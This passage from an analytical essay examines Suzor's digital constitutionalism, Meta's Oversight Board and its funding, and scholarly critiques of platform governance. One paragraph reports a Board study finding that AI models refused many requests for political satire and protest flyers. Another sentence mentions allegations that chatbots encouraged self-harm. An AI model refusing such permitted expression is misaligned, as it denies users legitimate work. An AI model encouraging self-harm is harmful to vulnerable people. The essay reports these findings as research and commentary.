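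This is second-hand evidence from private conversations, but Klonick followed the subject closely and the explanation fits what happened. It supports Suzor's view that companies accept limits when the public forces them to. But although the "techlash" of 2018 was aimed at all the large companies, only the one in the deepest trouble set up such a board. A company that treats its users just as arbitrarily but avoids a crisis like those over Myanmar or Cambridge Analytica may never face enough pressure to do the same.

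Yoshino adds that competitors had little to gain by joining. They saw the Board as under Meta's control, worried about confidentiality and expected Meta to get the credit. The Board also publishes all its opinions, so other companies can use them for free, and people at those companies have told him they do. Publishing them makes the Board more useful to the public but removes a reason for other companies to pay for it. Yoshino says that if the Board were starting today, many platforms should fund it, not just Meta. That would be a sensible answer to who pays, which Suzor had left open, but someone would still have to make the other companies contribute.

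Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, a Brazilian lawyer who is also on the Board, have proposed something similar for the companies that build AI models. They want independent and representative overseers, standards that a company cannot change on its own, and published decisions with reasons. Yoshino does not expect the companies to act on the proposal until AI causes a crisis comparable to the one that produced the Board, and thinks the crisis would have to be larger than the existing allegations that chatbots encouraged self-harm and suicide.

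Suzor has helped the Board extend its work to AI models. He was still a member in July 2026, when the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) credited him and two members of staff with leading the research. Suzor explains in *An Export We Don't Want* that they asked ten AI models from six companies for satirical poems and protest flyers about various governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that punish such criticism and 14% of requests about countries that do not, even though the requests came from Australia. The companies do not have to respond to the Board. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, no company other than Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the Board.

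### Whether Meta will keep paying

Klonick says that senior people at Meta who had opposed the Board, and tried to stop it while Facebook was setting it up, later came to support it, partly because it thinks through difficult questions for the company's policy staff. If she is right, the Board has gained some support inside Meta that doesn't depend on bad publicity.

That support did not protect the Board's budget. In early April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut the Board's funding significantly that year, had signalled more cuts in 2027 and 2028, and was referring fewer cases. Platformer's sources mentioned shifting priorities and the cost of building AI infrastructure. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026) reported that the news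 followed a year in which Meta had dismantled much of its moderation and handed more of the work to AI and users. One option under discussion was for the trust to create a new body to do similar work for other platforms, though none had asked for it.

In late May, Meta and the Board announced a reprieve. Carozza, the Board's co-chair, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would secure the Board's operations through 2028 and that Meta would keep referring difficult cases to it. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) noted that the Board did not disclose the amount, which heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* put at $13 million. Platformer's sources had been discussing what happens after 2028, and Meta has made no public promise about that period.

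## How scholars answered, 2020 to 2026

Scholars who argued with Suzor after 2019 worked mainly from his longer texts, especially his book *Lawless* and his 2018 article on digital constitutionalism. The publisher's page for *Lawless* lists 165 works that cite it. Some critics addressed digital constitutionalism as a whole and criticized Suzor among others. The critics were not replying to the essay, but their objections are relevant to it because it presents the book's argument.

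### The reception of *Lawless*

Most of the praise on the publisher's page comes from endorsements, which publishers usually collect to help sell a book. James Grimmelmann of Cornell University called *Lawless* "realistic but optimistic", and Tarleton Gillespie of Microsoft Research called its analysis "cautiously hopeful". Kate Klonick also endorsed it, and Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said it gave "real guidance". York's support is a little more significant than the others' because her organisation had taken a stricter position than Suzor on Cloudflare.

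The page also has extracts, chosen by the publisher, from two independent reviews. In *Choice*, a review magazine for academic libraries, H. L. Katz wrote that Suzor's evidence would help general readers and students think through his call for companies to limit themselves. In *Law Library Journal*, Andrea Alexander recommended the book to academic law libraries. Both reviewers were largely advising librarians on what to buy, so their approval is better evidence that the book is useful to students than that its argument is right.

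### Constitutional language without a constitution

Marta Maroni, then a doctoral candidate in law at the University of Helsinki, was more critical in her November 2020 review of Suzor's book for the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*. Terzis, in *Against digital constitutionalism* (2024), quotes her warning about "normalising the language of constitutionalism" in a setting that lacks its traditional standards. People who get used to hearing a company's rules described as constitutional may stop noticing that they have no vote, no court and no way to remove the people in charge.

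Facebook had encouraged this way of talking before the book came out. *Constitutional reflector* (2024), an article about the Oversight Board, quotes Mark Zuckerberg's 2017 promise to build "social infrastructure" for "a global community". In *Constitutional metaphors* (2024), Cowls, Darius and colleagues trace the rise of the "supreme court" comparison and treat it as part of how platform governance gains legitimacy.

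Suzor can reply that he uses constitutional language to point out what platforms lack. He called his book *Lawless*, he opposes applying the full standard for states to companies, and he rejected the supreme court comparison when he joined the Board. This is a good answer as long as critics are using the language, but a weaker defence of his call for "self-constitutionalization", because a company could describe itself in constitutional terms while keeping the power to drop the limits it sets itself.

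The legal scholar Róisín Costello developed this worry into a full argument in 2023. She first argues that a system should be called constitutional only if it restrains those in power and has binding rules that make them respect the restraints. The rules must be clear, accessible and made in advance, and nobody may enforce them arbitrarily. People subject to the rules must be entitled to rely on them and to challenge breaches. She also requires a minimum of respect for rights such as privacy and free expression.

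Costello considers Suzor's version of digital constitutionalism the most coherent of those she examines, because he asks for the restraints of the rule of law as well as a list of rights. But she thinks it still falls short, since nothing in it compels a company to keep to its limits in future.

She argues that the companies actually have "private policy". A government's policy is at least supposed to serve the public, whereas a company's rules rest on contracts and serve its own interests. The company decides how far its power extends and can change its mind later. Consumer law gives users some protection, but mostly a right to information, which does not restrain the company's power. Terzis quotes her description of the company as "self-empowered and minimally constrained". She argues that constitutional language hides this and may leave users thinking they have protections they don't.

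Costello's examples include the title Facebook once gave its terms of service, "Statement of Rights and Responsibilities", and the Oversight Board. Meta can say that an unpopular ruling was the Board's decision, and the Board can disown the conduct that led to the dispute. She also points out that if Meta ignored a decision, it would breach only a contract or a standard of corporate governance. Her point is about what would happen if Meta stopped obeying the rulings, so its record of obeying them doesn't refute it.

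Costello reads Suzor as relying mostly on contract law to bring constitutional values to platforms. This fits Suzor's early work, but *Lawless* relies more on public pressure and new outside institutions. Suzor intends these institutions to supply the compulsion that Costello finds missing, but he leaves their powers open, so he has recognised the problem without solving it.

Yilma (2025), in *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, defends the wider field of digital constitutionalism through its history. He is a founding member of a scholarly network devoted to the field, and he rejects the suggestion that it is "camouflage for private contractual policies". He credits Suzor's 2010 thesis with coining the term "digital constitutionalism", although it appears there only four times. But he thinks the many attempts to write bills of rights for the internet are central to the movement. These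 multiplied after Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance by the United States and its allies in 2013. Brazil passed a law of this kind in 2014, and Italy adopted a declaration in 2015. Campaign groups wrote others, and many of these texts were aimed at governments as well as companies. Palladino, Redeker and Celeste (2025), in *Civil society's role in constitutionalising global content governance*, also give campaigners a part in developing limits on how platforms treat content.

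Yilma shows that constitutional language doesn't belong to the companies. He is less help to Suzor on enforcement, because he defines digital constitutionalism as a "fundamentally hortatory" discussion, meaning one that urges people to act. Costello could agree with that definition and still say that nothing compels a company to listen. Yilma also finds Suzor's early account narrow, because it concentrated on private power and the rule of law. But Costello thinks the rule of law is the part that brings Suzor closest to a real constitution. Adding rights to Suzor's list also would not make the existing ones easier to enforce.

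### Where the companies' power comes from

Terzis accepts that digital constitutionalism responds to a real problem, but he thinks its supporters misunderstand how the companies became powerful. They tend to assume that the companies grew without law, whereas he argues that law helped build them. For example, the European Commission allowed Google to buy DoubleClick, an advertising company, and the European Union's data protection law treats direct marketing as a legitimate reason to process personal data.

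This objection mostly doesn't apply to Suzor's argument, despite the title *Lawless*, because he too holds that the law has given the companies much of their power. He and Terzis disagree about whether lawyers can use constitutional ideas to take some of that power back.

Terzis also dislikes talk of "constitutional moments". He cites Celeste for the phrase, not Suzor, and traces the idea to the American scholar Bruce Ackerman, who used it for times when a popular movement puts a new problem at the centre of politics. Terzis thinks the phrase implies that public and private power were in balance until digital technology upset that balance. He would rather start from the history of multinational corporations, which he follows back to at least the nineteenth century.

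Suzor doesn't need to assume any earlier balance, because public anger about corporate power can be new even if the power is old. Ackerman's definition is a bigger problem for him. If a constitutional moment requires a popular movement to succeed, nobody in 2019 could have known whether they were in one. Suzor avoids this problem by using the phrase to mean an opportunity, but then it means little more than that many people were angry and change was possible.

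Terzis's point about users is harder for Suzor to answer. Terzis argues that citizens can help to change a constitution, but users can only accept or refuse a contract someone else has written, and the companies treat them as a source of data. He thinks this also narrows public debate, since people can argue about which moderation strategy works best but cannot decide whether they want social media that runs on advertising. Suzor did ask companies to let human rights lawyers review their business practices, but those lawyers seem unlikely to persuade an employer to give up its main source of income. Julie Cohen had made a similar complaint about the Board.

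Terzis's alternative is much less practical for users. He says that meaningful change would require a say in how companies design their products, and he concedes that companies will not allow it. He asks lawyers to study how law has helped corporations gain power and to question their own part in it. This may eventually lead to better laws, but a person who has just lost an account would still be better off with reasons for the decision and a way to appeal it.

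### What liberal constitutions overlook

In *Critique of digital constitutionalism*, Golia (2023) wants to repair the field. He begins with *Lloyd v Google*, a British case brought on behalf of more than four million people whose data Google had allegedly used for commercial purposes without their consent. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled for Google. It held that each person would have to show material damage or distress, and that losing control of their data was not enough.

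Golia thinks the judgment follows from familiar liberal assumptions, and that activists who never question those assumptions can say little against it. He complains that most writers treat Western liberal constitutionalism as an unquestioned good that they need only apply to the digital world. In doing so, they tend to adopt its focus on political power, its picture of individuals as rational and free, and its heavy reliance on courts.

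Suzor mostly avoids these habits. He writes about private power, and he doubts that courts can police the internet or that users make informed choices about contracts. But he does treat the rule of law and human rights as good standards for platforms, and he describes human rights as universally agreed. Golia's criticism is fair on that point, because Suzor defends these values mainly by saying that people already share them, which gives those who don't share them no reason to accept them.

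Golia himself favours societal constitutionalism, which holds that constitutional problems can arise throughout society, including in companies, universities and the press. He cites *Lawless* among the works that refer to the theory. It covers harm that nobody intends. For instance, the way the drug industry organises research can make data easier to manipulate, which harms people's health. Suzor's tests work best when someone has made an identifiable decision, as Matthew Prince did at Cloudflare. They are less useful when a ranking system makes a whole society angrier without singling anyone out. According to Terzis, Golia's remedies include taxes on data collection and changes to corporate governance that would let people share in decisions.

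### Harms that nobody can appeal

Griffin (2023), in *Rethinking rights in social media governance*, makes a similar criticism of human rights, mainly targeting European law. According to leaked documents from 2021 that Griffin cites, about 90% of the "hateful" posts that Facebook's hate speech software removed criticised white people or men. Facebook's policy at the time treated attacks on privileged and marginalised groups as equivalent, and the company has since changed it.

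This example exposes a weakness in Suzor's test of equality, because a rule that ignores race can apply to everyone alike and still work against minorities. His test of transparency is more useful here, since publishing total figures for removals makes the pattern visible. Those figures came out only through a leak, which supports his demand for better data. But Facebook could not have worked out what a fair rule was just by publishing them.

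Griffin also doubts that appeals protect people equally. Under American copyright law, users rarely contest removals. Many lack the time or energy, and some may fear a legal dispute with a large copyright owner. Meta receives millions of appeals, which suggests that people will contest removals when it is easier and less risky. But this figure doesn't show which users gave up, so it only partly addresses the concern about equality.

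Platforms can also harm people without removing posts. Griffin argues that platforms reinforce stereotypes because stereotypes appeal to advertisers, so the most heavily promoted posts show women wearing makeup and men playing video games. A girl who grows up seeing such posts has no decision to appeal. Griffin also thinks that telling companies to respect human rights in general would do little, because such principles are too vague to force a change.

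Suzor agrees that human rights are not enough, but his worry is that nobody can make companies respect them. Griffin thinks they would miss many collective problems even if everyone respected them, and Suzor's reply doesn't answer that objection. Evelyn Douek's survey of the arguments for applying human rights law to platforms, which Griffin summarises, offers a better defence. Supporters say that human rights law gives people in different countries a common vocabulary and helps companies resist governments that want to censor users. They also call it "the least-worst option available". These are good reasons to keep using human rights, but not to expect them to deal with advertising. Griffin accepts that critics should use them pragmatically while developing other ideas about power and resources.

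### Who makes the rules

Monteiro's *Platform Federalism* (2026) starts from the public's unease about the companies' power. He cites a 2024 survey in which 78% of Americans said social media companies had too much power and influence in politics, up from 72% in 2020. These figures lend some support to Suzor's claim that companies were losing public acceptance. But they cover only one country, and people can resent a company's political influence while accepting its right to run its own site.

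Monteiro rejects two common responses to this power. Some politicians want platforms to be neutral between viewpoints, as Texas tried to require before the Supreme Court rebuffed it. He thinks this would stop platforms from doing the moderation that social media needs. Others, including the European Union, accept moderation and try to improve it with procedures and reports. Monteiro says they are "focusing on how, while ignoring who governs". Suzor mostly asks companies for changes of this second kind, including clearer rules, published reasons and appeals.

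Under Monteiro's plan, communities of users would have the main say over content rules, ranking algorithms and the design of the service. The platform would keep a limited list of powers and could step in when a community committed certain abuses. Users and the company would settle the division of power by collective bargaining. To get companies to agree, the law could protect them from liability for users' posts only if they adopted the system.

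Suzor gives users some role in governing by asking companies to consult them. But the company would still decide how much participation to allow, and the outside institutions he proposes would oversee the company without replacing it. Monteiro's objection therefore holds against the proposals as Suzor wrote them.

It is less clear that enough users want to govern. Hardly any took part when Facebook let them vote in 2012. Monteiro can reply that a vote among a billion strangers is a poor test, because he wants communities that can deliberate and organise. But those communities would have to keep deliberating and organising year after year, on services that most people use for entertainment.

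Users can also govern badly, for example if a community votes to silence a religious minority. Monteiro's plan relies on the platform to intervene when abuse is serious. Someone would then have to judge whether the community had broken the agreement, and its members would want reasons and a chance to appeal.
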